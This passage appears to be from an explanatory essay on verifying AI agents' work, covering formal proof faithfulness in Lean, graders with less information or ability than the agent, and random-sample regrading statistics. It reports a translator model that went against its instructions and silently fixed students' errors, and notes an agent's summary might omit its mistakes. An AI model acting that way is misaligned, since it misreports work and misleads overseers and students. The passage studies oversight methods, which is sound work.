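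The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a highest value. The formal version should say that there is a point *x* where the function is at least as high as at every point *y*. If a translator swaps the order, it says that for every *y* there is an *x* where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because *x* can be *y* itself. Lean would accept a proof of the swapped version, and a hurried reader might think it had proved the original theorem.

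Automatic translation is least reliable on incorrect work, where a check is most needed. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system translated students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged that it failed to keep the student's meaning in 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about eleven times as high. In 12 cases, the system went against its instructions and fixed a student's small slip that stopped the code from compiling. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction. When the translation removes a mistake, the student gets credit for a proof of something other than what they wrote.

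OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why somebody has to make these checks each time. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. That is weak evidence for Lean, because three papers picked at random would all lack code about 17% of the time. Xena considers Lean code a valuable signal, but warns that AI-written code needs tests first and that nobody had yet run them systematically on many of OpenAI's papers.

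The exception extends to any claim that people can state exactly, including many claims about software. It can't cover the tutor's effect on its pupils, because nobody can formally define what it means to understand fractions.

### When the grader knows less than the agent

An agent that has spent six hours on a program knows things about it that a new grader doesn't. The simplest fix is to give the grader the same material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges with and without the source documents they needed, using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good answers a judge passes and the share of bad ones it catches. Guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the documents scored 0.587 and the worst judge with them scored 0.775, so access to the documents mattered more than the choice of judge. The grader's evidence should come from the system's own records, though,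 because the agent's summary could leave out its mistakes.

Sometimes a grader flags a problem but the flag has no effect on the result. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A model judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations, but the automatic pass/fail gate didn't fail any of them, because it checked only for crashes and a few fixed errors and ignored the judge's notes. The judge's form also had no category for problems such as losing track of the customer's basket, so the judge recorded nearly all of these under "brand voice". A more knowledgeable judge would not have changed which conversations passed unless someone had also connected its verdicts to the gate.

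### When the grader is weaker than the agent

A grader's lack of ability is harder to fix than a lack of information. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, models weaker than that one got too much credit and stronger ones too little. A correct answer earned no credit if the model that supplied the key had got the question wrong. A weak grader of this kind would give a tutor lower marks for improving.

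A grader doesn't always need to be able to do the work it grades. The Lean kernel could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though it could never find one, and a pupil who can't solve an equation can still check an answer by substituting it. The objection that a grader needs this ability is strongest when checking is about as hard as doing the work, as in judging which of two business strategies is wiser.

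There is also some evidence that smaller models can usefully supervise larger ones. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models' accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points from 75.1%. The gains were largest on tasks where the two models made different mistakes. The larger models ended up more accurate than their supervisors, which had been trained on the tasks with correct answers and had started 4.1 points ahead. Because the supervisors were better at the tasks to begin with, the result supports using a small specialist as a grader but is little evidence about a grader that is worse at the task.

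### Regrading a random sample

Checking everything can be too slow. If the tutor writes 10,000 solutions a year and a teacher needs five minutes for each, regrading them all would take over 800 hours. Regrading 100 would take about one working day. If 12% of all the solutions are wrong but passed the automatic grader, the teacher would find about 12 such solutions in that sample and, with the usual 95% margin of error, would estimate the true rate at between about 6% and 18%. Regrading 400 would narrow the range to between 9% and 15%. The precision depends almost entirely on the number regraded, not the total, so sampling takes less of the teacher's time per solution as the tutor writes more solutions.

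*Beyond Task Completion* used this method to check its model judge. People reviewed 150 randomly chosen verdicts and confirmed 89.3% of them. If the people were right, the judge's accuracy was probably between about 84% and 94%.

A sample can also correct the automatic grader's figures for the work that nobody regraded. The formula, which comes from medical screening, is

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

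Suppose the grader flags 8% of solutions, and in the sample it caught 40% of the wrong ones and never flagged a correct one. The true error rate is then 0.08 ÷ 0.4, or 20%. The formula works only if the grader catches some errors, because a flag rate of zero stays zero however it is scaled. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues' gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

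Sampling works badly for rare faults. If one solution in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including one. The school would need to regrade about 3,000 solutions to have a 95% chance. Finding no faults in *n* randomly chosen solutions shows only that the true rate is probably below about 3 ÷ *n*. So a clean sample of 100 is compatible with a fault rate of up to 3%, or 300 faulty solutions out of 10,000.

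The sample must also be random, and the agent must not be able to choose it or tell which work is in it. A teacher who regrades only the solutions that pupils complain about will find many errors but learn little about the overall error rate, and will miss any wrong solution that looks convincing.

Regrading finished work catches some mistakes too late. If the tutor can also email parents or delete records, the school could require a person to approve those actions beforehand and check a sample of the rest. It would be risky to stop sampling the routine work, because the school's list of dangerous actions may be incomplete.
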